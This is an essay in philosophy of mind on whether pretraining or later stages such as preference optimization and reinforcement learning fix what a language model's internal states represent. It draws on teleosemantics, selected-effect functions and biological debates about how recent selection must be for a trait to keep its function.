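# Which training stage determines what a language model's internal states represent

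## Training stages, success conditions and functions that come from history

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A chatbot built on one will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The network's internal states, which are patterns of numerical activity, influence which word it produces. Developers shape those states in several rounds of training that reward different things. In the first round, the network practices predicting the next word in a vast body of text, and training reinforces a state that contributes to predicting "Canberra" because that word is likely at that point. In a later round, people compare answers, and training reinforces the same state because they approved of the answer it led to. The state might be about a city and its legal status, the habits of people who write about Australia, or what raters like to read.

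These candidates usually lead to the same answer, but not where popular usage differs from the facts. The philosopher Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, thinks that "Australia" probably appears in text with "Sydney" more often than with the actual capital, Canberra. A state that followed the word pairings would then push the model toward a different answer from one that followed the political facts.

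Some philosophical theories hold that a state represents whatever past selection favored it for tracking. This rule is workable for a creature with one history of selection, but a language model has several, from its different training stages, and they can conflict.

### What a theory of content has to explain

The *representational content* of an internal state is what the state is about, and so the condition under which it is accurate. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of the thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris, which is true if he did and false otherwise.

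Falsehood is harder to explain than truth. If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this causal view, the content of her state is "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Any other apparent error would become part of the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also applies to networks. Suppose a state becomes active for true statements about capitals and sometimes for popular mistakes such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". On the causal view, the state represents "true or popular" and is never wrong. To say that the network *misrepresented* something, one needs a standard that does not change to fit the state's errors.

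### Functions as the source of the standard

Biology has a standard of that kind. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. On the dominant account, this is because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A trait's *selected-effect function* is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this account to language models. The account distinguishes functions from accidental benefits. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but that is not why people have noses (*Teleological Notions in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996). The account also allows a trait to fail at its function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because the damage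 does not change the history of selection.

Several philosophers hold that learning, as well as evolution, can give something a function, and they include the conditioning of an animal by reward. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a theory that based content on biological evolution alone would have trouble with any system that did not evolve, while one that also counts learning from feedback can at least be applied to language models.

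Functions can also change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, later because they kept animals warm, and later still because they helped animals fly. Defenders of a *modern-history theory* therefore consider only the selection that has recently maintained a trait, though other philosophers dispute this restriction.

*Teleosemantics* holds that a state's content depends on functions. In Papineau's version, a state R prompts some behavior B, and the mechanism that uses R has an end E. R represents the condition C under which B brings about E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain call. Looking up protects them if an eagle is overhead, so the call means "eagle". It would still mean that if nearly every call were a false alarm set off by a cloud, because looking up at a cloud has never protected a monkey. So how often a state is right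 does not determine its content. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that a language model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to track facts.

A standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are usually flies that feed it. Teleosemanticists agree that this history of feeding helps determine what the frog's visual state represents, but they disagree about what that content is. Ruth Millikan says the state means "frog food here", because the prey-catching mechanism needed food to be there to do its job. Karen Neander gives the content as "something small, dark and moving", because a frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favored a sensitivity that no frog had. Others prefer "fly". The choice affects what counts as a mistake. If the frog snaps at a black pellet,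 it has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. Jerry Fodor used the case as an objection, because the history of selection seems to favor neither description over the other where flies and small dark things always occur together.

This indeterminacy also arises for language models, because true answers and likely words occur together in most training text, much as flies and dark specks do in the pond. But whereas food always determined which frogs flourished, what determines which of a language model's states survive changes partway through training.

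### How developers train a model

A network begins with random *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. In *pretraining*, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. Training on trillions of tokens produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but may follow a question with another question instead of answering it.

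*Supervised fine-tuning* uses much the same procedure on different material. Developers supply prompts with good answers, and the network learns to produce similar ones. In *preference optimization*, raters mark one of two answers as better, and training makes such answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, and then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Many current recipes add reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, for instance by testing whether a calculation is correct or a piece of code runs as it should. Training then reinforces the answers that pass.

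Unlike all of these procedures, *in-context adaptation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters only its activity. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a prompt gave models examples of color words matched to numerical color coordinates, and the models had to extend the mapping to other words. Whether an answer for "cyan" is good depends on what cyan looks like, though no training stage had set that task.

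Developers do not always run the stages in this order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) stays close to it. Its reasoning model goes through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen more carefully, and an extension to longer documents. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards follow. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the stages before fine-tuning took about 47 days and the rest about nine. The two parts overlap in content, however. The team deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining, so the base model had already been trained on material like that used in fine-tuning. They also released a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

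Other recipes depart further. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence put reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning in its largest model. The team trained five copies on five kinds of task, with a verifier scoring the outcomes, merged their weights, and finished with demonstrations aimed at the remaining weaknesses. Two of the team's smaller models then go through a brief preference stage to stop them from repeating themselves in loops. The smallest model's training alternates between mathematics and coding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a single final model that learns to match their outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, likens frontier training to a loop.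 DeepSeek's earlier R1 model went through demonstrations and reinforcement learning twice, and the second set of demonstrations came from the model's own best outputs.

If content depended only on the latest training stage, the relevant history would be demonstrations for the largest K2-Horizon model and checked or otherwise rewarded answers for Olmo 3's reasoning model, even where the two give the same reply about Australia. Merging adds a further difficulty, because the five copies were trained in parallel, so that part of the training has no latest history.

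### Four things a state might track

Each training stage has a *success condition*, which is what must be true for an output to count as good at that stage. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that hasn't been retrained still answers "Warsaw". With the same internal states, the model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because people go on writing "Warsaw".

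We need to distinguish four things a state might track, and we can do so in the Australian case by asking when "Sydney" would be the good answer.

| What the state might track | When "Sydney" would be the good answer |
|---|---|
| The facts | Only if Australia moved its capital |
| Likely text | When the document is by someone with a poor grasp of geography |
| What raters approve | When the raters believe that Sydney is the capital |
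| The task in the prompt | When the examples pair each country with its largest city |

Raters can reward only what looks accurate to them, so their ratings can differ from the facts even when developers ask them to reward accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, emphasizes this gap and concludes that fine-tuning shifts what a model's states represent toward human beliefs. Automatic checkers do not fit neatly into the table, because success coincides with the facts when a checker passes only correct answers, but a faulty checker creates the same gap as a mistaken rater.

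A training stage's success condition is not enough to establish what a state represents. Williams describes how a model that has had only pretraining might produce the text of a writer who is bad at geography. It could start from a state that corresponds to the real capitals and then shift its answer away from the truth. One step would then depend on the facts, even though success in pretraining means producing likely text. The model might instead have no such step and go directly from one class of words to another. The success condition is the same in both cases, so only evidence about the mechanism could distinguish them.

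The heart offers a precedent for the first possibility. It ultimately contributes to survival, but Papineau points out that its *specific* function is to pump, the job that sets it apart from the lungs and vessels. Likewise, a state inside a network might have the job of tracking the facts even though the network as a whole is rewarded for something else. Such a state would have a *truth-directed function*, meaning the function of varying with how things are, acquired because doing so contributed to success. A state that correlates with the truth only by accident, or because both go along with common phrasing, has no such function. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that tracking truth is useful in so many contexts that models may well represent whether certain sentences are true. This makes truth-directed functions plausible, but doesn't show that any particular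 state has one.

### Content and loss

Two questions follow, and answering one does not settle the other. First, when the stages reward different things, which stage determines what a state represents? Second, if an early stage gave a state a truth-directed function, can a later stage remove that function?

Suppose pretraining gave a state the function of tracking capital cities, because representing the correct capital helped the model predict text. If raters then favor accurate answers during preference optimization, the state also helps the model win approval. One could hold that the state keeps its old content, or that it gains a second function alongside the first. So someone who thinks pretraining determines content and someone who thinks preference optimization does could disagree about what the state represents and still agree that it keeps its truth-directed function.

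If the raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia, training could alter the state itself until it varies with their opinion. Or it could leave the state alone and change only how later parts of the network use it, in which case the state still varies with the real capital but no longer contributes to the answers that earn approval. Someone who examined the network's activity might then find "Canberra" there while the model answered "Sydney". This would show that the correlation had survived training, but whether the state had also kept its function depends on whether a function, once acquired, requires anything further to persist.

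## What philosophers say about which training stage gives a model's states their content

Philosophers who disagree about what a language model's states represent mostly agree that training is a kind of selection. It keeps the internal states that help to lower the error or raise the reward, and alters others. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) check language models against five conditions from theories of representation, and judge that current training methods meet the one about selection. But selection always favors a state for some particular effect, and we can know that selection took place without knowing which effect it was. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, and that later training adds other rewards. So we can accept their conclusion and still not know whether a state in the finished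 model is about Canberra, the word "Canberra" or the opinions of raters.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that a model's states can be about the world. Looking back on the paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière called the one from post-training their most straightforward. It goes roughly like this:

1. A state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system uses this information, and past selection favored the state for carrying it.
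2. People write about the world they live in, so a model that learns from their text can have states that carry information about that world.
3. When raters reward factual accuracy, preference optimization reinforces the states that help a model to give accurate answers.
4. Those states help because they carry information about the facts.

It follows that some states of a post-trained model represent facts as well as patterns in text.

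Anyone who thinks a system must encounter a thing to represent it will find the second premise weak. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they heard of it from others, who heard of it from people who had handled it. They argue that a language model is another link in this kind of chain.

They illustrate the third premise with an idealized case in which judges compare pairs of answers and mark the more truthful one, ignoring everything else. Direct preference optimization then makes such answers more probable. Success now depends on whether the answer fits the facts, which it didn't when the model was only continuing text. Accuracy is the clearest case, but helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since whether advice helps someone depends on what happens when they follow it.

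Real raters judge several qualities at once. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where the raters emphasized accuracy, which seems reasonable.

The fourth premise is less secure, because a model can become more accurate without tracking more facts. It might, for example, learn to decline questions that look hard. The raters' preference for accuracy would then have reinforced a state that responds to the difficulty of questions. The argument makes it plausible that some states have the function of tracking facts, but identifying them requires evidence about the mechanism.

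### The argument from pretraining

Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative argument distinguishes two kinds of function. A language model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token. An *ultimate* function is a broader job that the model does by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. They argue that pretraining can establish ultimate functions without help from raters.

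People can describe a single situation in a great many ways. A network could memorize the descriptions one by one, or it could encode the situation and derive the wording from that. Treaties, travel guides and quiz books mention Poland's capital in thousands of different sentences, and one stored link between Poland and Warsaw helps to predict them all. Encoding the situation takes far fewer weights, so training favors it. A state that training preserves for this reason has the function of tracking the situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a mathematical result showing that learning to predict text as well as possible is equivalent to finding the most efficient way to compress it.

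They claim this only for limited domains. Their main example is a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed states that track the board. Othello's strict rules tie a game's transcript to the position of its pieces, while most writing is tied much more loosely to its subject.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pretraining can give a model's states their content. A model could learn to predict the tokens of a sophisticated artificial language very well even if no expression in that language referred to anything, and its states would then have nothing in the world to be about. Since pretraining on English is the same procedure, Grindrod concludes that it does not give a model functions that involve the world.

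This shows that a model can succeed at prediction without tracking a world when there is no world to track. English text about Warsaw is shaped by a real city, so a procedure for finding the hidden causes of text may find different things in the two languages. Grindrod accepts something close to this earlier in the same paper, where he argues against skeptics that models can pick up hidden variables that nobody marked in the training text, and that these may include aspects of meaning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because pretraining rewards prediction, predicting tokens is all a model does. One mistake in this inference is to treat the training objective as a full description of the system it shaped.

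A more serious problem is that efficient prediction does not favor representing the facts over other things that shape text, such as what writers believe. When a writer wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, that belief explains the next word better than the fact does. An efficient model of human writing would probably need to track the facts, writers' beliefs and who is writing. The argument from pretraining therefore gives good reason to expect states that represent more than word patterns, but less reason to conclude which of these things a given state represents.

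### What counts as success after Poland moves its capital

Williams also reaches one conclusion about pretraining and another about human feedback, but starts from a different theory, in which an internal structure represents an external one if the two share a pattern of relations and this shared pattern explains why the system succeeds. For example, a rat's brain has cells that fire when the rat is in particular places, and the cells for neighboring places are strongly connected. The rat may find short routes because these connections mirror the layout of its surroundings. Shared patterns are very common and most of them don't represent anything, so the theory needs an account of what counts as success.

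Williams adapts a definition of success from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Under this definition, an outcome is a success if past outcomes of the same kind helped create or reinforce the behavior that now produces it. In pretraining, the size and direction of each adjustment depend on the gap between the model's prediction and the actual next token. If the most likely continuation is false, its falsehood doesn't affect the adjustment. Raters judging honesty, by contrast, mark an answer down because it is false. Williams concludes that a base model's task is to produce likely continuations, and that human feedback can make truth part of the task.

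This determines which standard applies if Poland moves its capital to Kraków without anyone noticing. The answer "Warsaw" would still be a success for a base model but would become a failure for a model that raters trained for accuracy, even if both models reached it through the same internal steps.

The case distinguishes the facts from the text, but not from the raters' beliefs. The raters gave their verdicts before the move, when Warsaw was the capital and they believed it was. If they had started work a week after the move, they would still have approved "Warsaw". So the outcome that reinforced the behavior could have been "naming the capital" or "naming the city that raters take to be the capital". Actual training would include some questions that raters get wrong, and on those it would have reinforced the answer the raters believed.

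Williams also seems to trace causes further back for human feedback than for pretraining. For pretraining, Williams considers only the direct cause of the adjustment, which is the next token. For human feedback, the direct cause is a score from the reward model, but Williams looks past the score and the rater's choice to the rater's reason for choosing. Writers have reasons too, and they usually write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital. If we look equally far back in both stages, both have some connection with the facts. If we stop at the direct cause, we find tokens in pretraining and scores in human feedback.

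Williams could answer that raters have instructions to judge accuracy, while a pretraining corpus contains novels and jokes as well as encyclopedias. The difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks as developers choose pretraining text more carefully.

Williams's conclusion also concerns the whole model's task. A base model might still track real capitals as a step toward producing likely text. Williams proposes to test for such steps by altering the internal structure and measuring the effect on the model's success. Since success means producing likely text for a base model and giving true answers for one that raters have trained, the same structure could in principle represent different things in the two models.

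### Facts, or what people believe about them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. In the paper's view, neither stage makes the states represent facts about the world. The paper bases this on teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on its history of selection.

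A rater's beliefs, rather than the facts themselves, determine which states survive training. If the facts changed but the rater's beliefs did not, the reward would stay the same, but it would change if the beliefs did, even with the same facts.

The same comparison can be repeated one step later. If the rater's choice stays fixed while the belief behind it changes, the reward stays the same. By this reasoning, the states would represent mouse clicks or the reward model's output, which hardly anyone wants to claim. One could reply that beliefs explain the pattern across thousands of choices, while any single click may be a slip. But facts explain much of the pattern across thousands of beliefs in the same way. Anyone who holds that the states represent raters' beliefs therefore needs a reason to choose beliefs over clicks that isn't also a reason to choose facts over beliefs.

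In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a 2026 paper in a journal issue dated 2023, Cojocariu bases an objection on the contrast between language models and frogs. Cojocariu grants that training is a selection process, but asks what it selects for. A frog's states represent the same world that determines whether it eats, and a fly feeds the frog whatever anybody believes about it. A model receives only a number that depends on raters' judgment of a piece of text. The raters have contact with the world, and the model's connection with the world depends on theirs. Cojocariu identifies three differences between models and the animals for which philosophers developed teleosemantics: models learn from text instead of from encounters, the standard of correctness comes from other people's contact with the world, and success means producing suitable language instead of staying alive.

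*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related complaint that nothing guarantees a model's states stay connected with the world, because people supply the training text, ratings and prompts and can alter all of them freely. However, teleosemantics does not require a guarantee, as the vervet monkeys' false alarms illustrate.

Cojocariu's point about the borrowed standard is harder to answer, but it may not be enough on its own. Suppose a handler trains a dog to find explosives by rewarding it. The handler's judgment decides which behavior the training reinforces, and the dog has no use for explosives, yet it still seems natural to say that the dog's state represents them. The dog can smell explosives, though, and a text-only model has no comparable contact with anything it represents. So the objection depends mainly on the model's lack of direct contact, and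 Coelho Mollo and Millière can again appeal to people who know of uranium only by hearsay. Cojocariu would reply that such people have encountered plenty of other things, and that their words rest on those encounters.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states only ever tracked text about the world. But a frog in a pond full of floating black pellets would also keep snapping, and on Millikan's account its states would misrepresent the pellets. The model's outdated answer can likewise misrepresent the world. The Martian case, like the Polish one, shows that the model no longer tracks the facts, but tracking them could still have been its function.

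The objection also applies less well to some newer forms of training. When a program runs a model's code and rewards the model if the code works, the reward depends on what the code does, although people wrote the tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots, where training favors states that help the robot produce a physical result. Even if Cojocariu is right about raters, these stages might still connect a model with the world directly, at least for what they test.

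### Whether a small amount of training can matter so much

If human feedback makes some of a model's states about the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, and pretraining does not, then a base model's states are about nothing beyond text. Feedback training is fairly short, and Grindrod argues that it would be strange if "a relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between meaning and its absence. People ask whether language models mean anything because the models perform so impressively, and that performance comes mostly from pretraining. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, did better on a range of language tasks than earlier fine-tuned models.

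Grindrod's own solution is to use theories of language here instead of theories of mental content. Words already have meanings in a community, and a model that uses the community's words may produce meaningful sentences even if its internal states represent nothing. This could explain why "Canberra" in the model's output refers to Canberra, but it leaves the internal states without content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Grindrod conflates two questions, since how capable a system is has no bearing on whether its states have content. Quite simple animals have states that represent things, and a very capable system might have none. A training procedure could introduce a new standard of correctness even if it added little to a model's abilities.

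This answers the objection as Grindrod states it. The premise that fine-tuning procedures are marginal is also out of date. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do.

But the reply doesn't answer a different worry about marginality. Selected-effect functions depend on why a state is there. If pretraining built a state that tracks capitals, and later training left it unchanged, then pretraining seems to explain its presence, however much the raters valued accuracy. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote that states which help a model produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to success. On that view, later training can give a state a function by keeping it, even if pretraining built it. One would then have to show that fine-tuning kept the state because it was useful. The state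 might have persisted only because nothing in later training disturbed it, and the weights would look the same in either case.

### Two models with the same weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière test their account on two imaginary models. They base the first, Swamp LLM, on a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms an exact duplicate of a living person. Swamp LLM starts with random weights, as any network does, but they happen to match those of a fully trained model, so it would answer every question the same way that model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states represent nothing, because no history of selection makes some of its answers successes and others failures.

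They add that even a brief period of training would start to give the duplicate's states functions. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that in the original case, too, the duplicate's thoughts may start without meaning and soon acquire it as its brain adjusts them to fit what it sees.

The other imaginary case, Lucky Pre-Training, bears more directly on the training stages. One model goes through pretraining and post-training, while another goes through only pretraining and by chance ends up with the same weights. Unlike Swamp LLM, the second model has a history of learning, but that history differs from the first model's. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second model has only whatever content pretraining can provide. If a state in the first model gets its content from the raters, the same state in the second lacks that content, even though the two models are physically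 alike and both answer "Canberra".

Many people will take this as a reason to reject the theory, because if the models behave identically in every situation, the difference in content seems to explain nothing. Defenders can say that functions explain how a state came to be there and were never supposed to predict what it will do next. A perfect accidental copy of a heart would also pump as well as the original, even though, on this theory, it would not have the function of pumping.

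*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) sides with the critics. The abstract points out that researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to know how those states contribute to the tasks people use the model for now, and that the model's training history has little to do with this. The paper proposes *deployment functions* instead. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever it was trained on. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. Forming those plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans didn't know about them.

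The positions give different verdicts on the two identical models:

| Position | After pretraining and post-training | After pretraining alone, with the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Some states represent facts, through either stage | Only the content that pretraining can provide |
| Williams | Truth can be part of the task | The task is likely text, perhaps with fact-tracking steps |
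| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Human beliefs | Co-occurrence statistics |
| Grindrod | No mental content, though the words can have meaning | The same |
| Cojocariu | No reference to the world | The same |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | Whatever its present use requires | The same, if people use it in the same way |

If deployment functions determined content, the conflict between training stages would be irrelevant, but content would vary with the user's purpose. The same state could be accurate when someone uses the model to check facts and inaccurate when that person uses it to imitate a badly informed character. Users and developers can also have conflicting purposes, so a conflict between people would replace the one between stages. Finally, Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to explain how a state could have meaning that does not depend on what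 people make of it, and basing content on people's purposes would mean giving up that aim.

For theories that do rely on history, Lucky Pre-Training limits what experiments can establish. No measurement of the weights or the activity could distinguish the two models, so researchers also need a record of how the model was trained. Similar cases also arise without coincidence. Developers often release a base model together with its post-trained version, and any state that post-training left unchanged appears in both releases with different histories.

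### When a later stage rewards something else

Philosophers who grant that a model's states have some content say much more about what each training stage can add than about what it can remove. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a robot that uses a language model whose weights stay fixed, and say that the language model keeps whatever content it had. Further training a model for robot control adds a standard of success that complements the content it inherited. In both examples, the later use is compatible with the earlier function. Williams assigns one task to purely pretrained models and another to models trained with human feedback, but gives no rule for cases where the two tasks call for different answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the word "redirect" for what fine-tuning does to representation, which suggests that the new content replaces the old.

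Whether new functions add to old ones or replace them matters if training continues after Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Suppose pretraining gave a state the function of tracking capitals, and raters who have not heard about the move now reward "Warsaw" a thousand times. If new functions only add to old ones, the state is failing to perform its original function, and training reinforces it each time it fails. If new functions replace old ones, the state eventually comes to represent what raters believe, and "Warsaw" becomes accurate again without any change in Poland or in the model's answer.

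Coelho Mollo and Millière do not say when that point would come. Their remarks on Swamp LLM imply that a new function can begin to form quickly, but not how long an old one lasts once training stops rewarding it. They also regard philosophical worries about whether content is determinate as misguided, and suggest in 2026 that a model's states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept. Perhaps a state with this history represents neither the capital nor the raters' opinion of it. But deciding whether the model's "Warsaw" is a mistake still requires knowing whether the state has kept the function that pretraining gave it. That depends on how recently selection must have favored a state for its function to continue.

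## How recent selection must be

Philosophers of biology have argued since at least the early 1990s about how long an organ or behavior keeps its function after the selection that created it ends. Most of their definitions derive from Larry Wright's 1973 formula, on which, roughly, the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats much of the next twenty years' work as refinement of this idea. The word "because" refers to the past, but the formula does not specify how far back to look. This hardly matters for hearts, which have always pumped blood, but it matters a great deal for a trait whose role has changed or disappeared.

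### Definitions with no time limit

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways something can acquire a *proper function*. First, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of features it shares with them, and if it exists because they did F. Hearts have the function of pumping blood in this way. Second, if a mechanism has the function F and normally performs it by producing things of a certain kind, those things have the function F too. Neither condition specifies how recent the relevant history must be, so pumping that took place fifty million years ago counts as much as last year's, provided it is part of the reason the heart exists.

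Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's function as the effect that natural selection selected it for, and again the definition doesn't specify a period. But Neander may have had one in mind. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, reports that Neander takes the theory to refer to the recent evolutionary past, and separates working traits from useless leftovers on that basis.

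Such leftovers, or *vestigial traits*, are the main problem for a definition with no time limit. Selection once favored good eyesight in the ancestors of blind cave fish. Under such a definition, the shrunken eyes of all cave fish would therefore still have the function of seeing, and would all be defective. Biologists, however, regard these eyes as having no function.

Griffiths thinks that Millikan, who designed the definition for use in the philosophy of language, had little need to deal with vestiges. Millikan offers it as a theoretical definition, one that identifies what functions are in the way that "H2O" identifies what water is, so it does not have to match biologists' usage in every case. But a theory of function for biology can hardly ignore vestiges.

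### Godfrey-Smith's five clauses

In 1994 Godfrey-Smith put a time limit into the definition itself. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes it in full. Applied to a feather on a living bird, its five clauses come to this:

1. The feather belongs to a family of similar things, namely feathers.
2. Members of the family are parts of real biological systems of one type, in this case birds.
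3. Later members copy certain features from earlier ones, such as the microscopic hooks that hold a feather together.
4. One reason feathers exist now is that past feathers succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of birds.
5. Selection favored those feathers because they did something in particular, such as aiding flight, by means of the copied features.

The "something in particular" in the fifth clause is the function. The first and third clauses keep Millikan's idea of copying, and the fourth adds the time limit.

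One reason for the limit is that selection may at first have favored a trait for something quite different from what it does now. The paleontologist John Ostrom suggested that feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, while Alan Feduccia has argued that they arose for flight. We can know what a swallow's wing feathers are for without settling that dispute. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. The organs some eels use to stun their prey may once have only sensed it, and the neurotransmitters in our brains may have started as signals between individuals. Godfrey-Smith argues that recent selection is easier to make inferences about and more likely to have favored the effect we think of as the function.

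These cases count most against a theory that defines a trait's function only by its origin. Millikan's and Neander's definitions cover the whole history of selection, so if selection favored feathers first for warmth and later for flight, both effects are functions. The difficulty is that an effect then remains a function even after selection stops favoring it.

The other reason comes from the study of animal behavior. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about why a behavior occurs: what mechanism causes it, what its current function is, how it evolved, and how it develops in the individual. If a trait's function is simply its evolutionary history, the second and third questions become the same. A time limit keeps them slightly distinct. An explanation by function is then a special kind of evolutionary explanation that cites only recent natural selection, while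 others may cite any period or appeal to chance. Schwartz finds this distinction unimpressive but doubts that biology needs a stronger one.

### Griffiths's measure of recency

Godfrey-Smith does not define "recent". The year before, Griffiths had offered a measure based on how long a useless trait takes to shrink. Building a trait uses resources, so a trait that stops being useful tends to shrink, as the eyes of cave animals have. Biologists call this *regressive evolution*. It requires variants, such as animals born with smaller eyes, and how soon these arise depends on the mutation rate and the population size. An *evolutionarily significant period* for a trait is long enough that we would expect sufficient variants to arise for the trait to regress significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness. The period therefore differs from trait to trait, and the same trait can be a vestige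 in one population but not in another.

A trait is a vestige *relative to* an effect if it has not contributed to fitness through that effect for an evolutionarily significant period. If this is true of all its past functions, it is a vestige outright. A vestige need not have shrunk. Griffiths takes an example from Darwin, who thought that some primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack. The behavior later came to express anger too, and in humans it only expresses anger. The human expression is intact and useful, but it is a vestige relative to attack.

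Counting selection over a long enough period also keeps traits from losing their functions too easily. If a trait lost its function whenever it could not perform that function, no organ could malfunction, and a trait could lose its function over a few bad seasons and regain it in the next good one.

On Griffiths's full definition, a trait has the function F if a "proximal" selective explanation of why some members of the population have the trait must include F's contribution to fitness. An explanation is proximal if it involves selection during the last evolutionarily significant period.

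The words "some members" are there to correct a version of Neander's definition, which required the genes behind a trait to have become more common. Griffiths's counterexample is a standard model in evolutionary theory. In a population of "Doves", animals settle disputes by posturing and retreat if attacked. "Hawks", which fight, then arrive and spread quickly. As they multiply, they injure one another more often, until the proportions of the two types stabilize. Doves are now rarer, but those that remain are there because Doves avoid injury. So selection can give a trait a function, in this case avoiding injury, by preserving the trait even as it becomes less common.

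Griffiths's definition differs most clearly from Godfrey-Smith's when no variants happen to arise. Suppose a population of fish finds food by sight, and by chance no fish with worse eyes appears for an evolutionarily significant period. Selection has had no differences to act on, so the eyes have had no recent success under selection. By Godfrey-Smith's fourth clause, seeing is then no longer their function, although every fish still uses them to find food. Griffiths's definition avoids this result because it also counts selection that *would* have acted if mutations had arisen at the expected rate. Griffiths credits Neander with pointing out the need for this addition.

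If the same chance shortage of mutations occurs in fish living in a dark cave, their eyes still work. Griffiths nonetheless classes the eyes as vestiges, because enough time has passed for them to regress at the normal mutation rate. Under this definition, a chance shortage of mutations does not affect whether a trait has a function.

### Useful traits that persist for other reasons

Schwartz objects that a trait can remain useful without recent selection for its usefulness. Natural selection requires individuals to differ in a trait, to pass the difference on to their offspring, and to do better or worse because of it. For most traits in most populations, biologists lack the data to show that all three conditions have recently been met.

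The differences may be missing, and selection tends to reduce them. Animals whose young reliably develop a vital organ leave more descendants than animals whose young sometimes lack it. Selection therefore favors genetic arrangements that protect the organ's development against mutations, a process called *canalization*. Andreas Wagner's computer models of evolution produce this effect, and Stephen Stearns and Tadeusz Kawecki found some evidence of it in fruit flies. When they inserted pieces of DNA to cause random genetic changes, the traits they had estimated to matter more to the flies' fitness varied less. If this holds generally, the modern-history requirement is hardest to meet for the traits whose functions are most obvious.

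Schwartz admits that canalization may seldom remove all the variation. Feathers depend on a great deal of genetic code, so a bird with inferior feathers has presumably hatched recently. But that bird may have died for a reason unrelated to flight. Schwartz imagines a mutation that makes feathers worse for flight and also worse at keeping a chick warm or prompting its parents to feed it, so the chick dies in the nest. In this case, selection keeps the better feathers common for warmth or getting fed rather than for flight, since no bird with the worse feathers lives long enough to fly badly. Terrill and Shultz lend the example some support in *On the multifunctionality of feathers and the evolution of birds*, where they point out that any given feather performs many functions over its lifetime.

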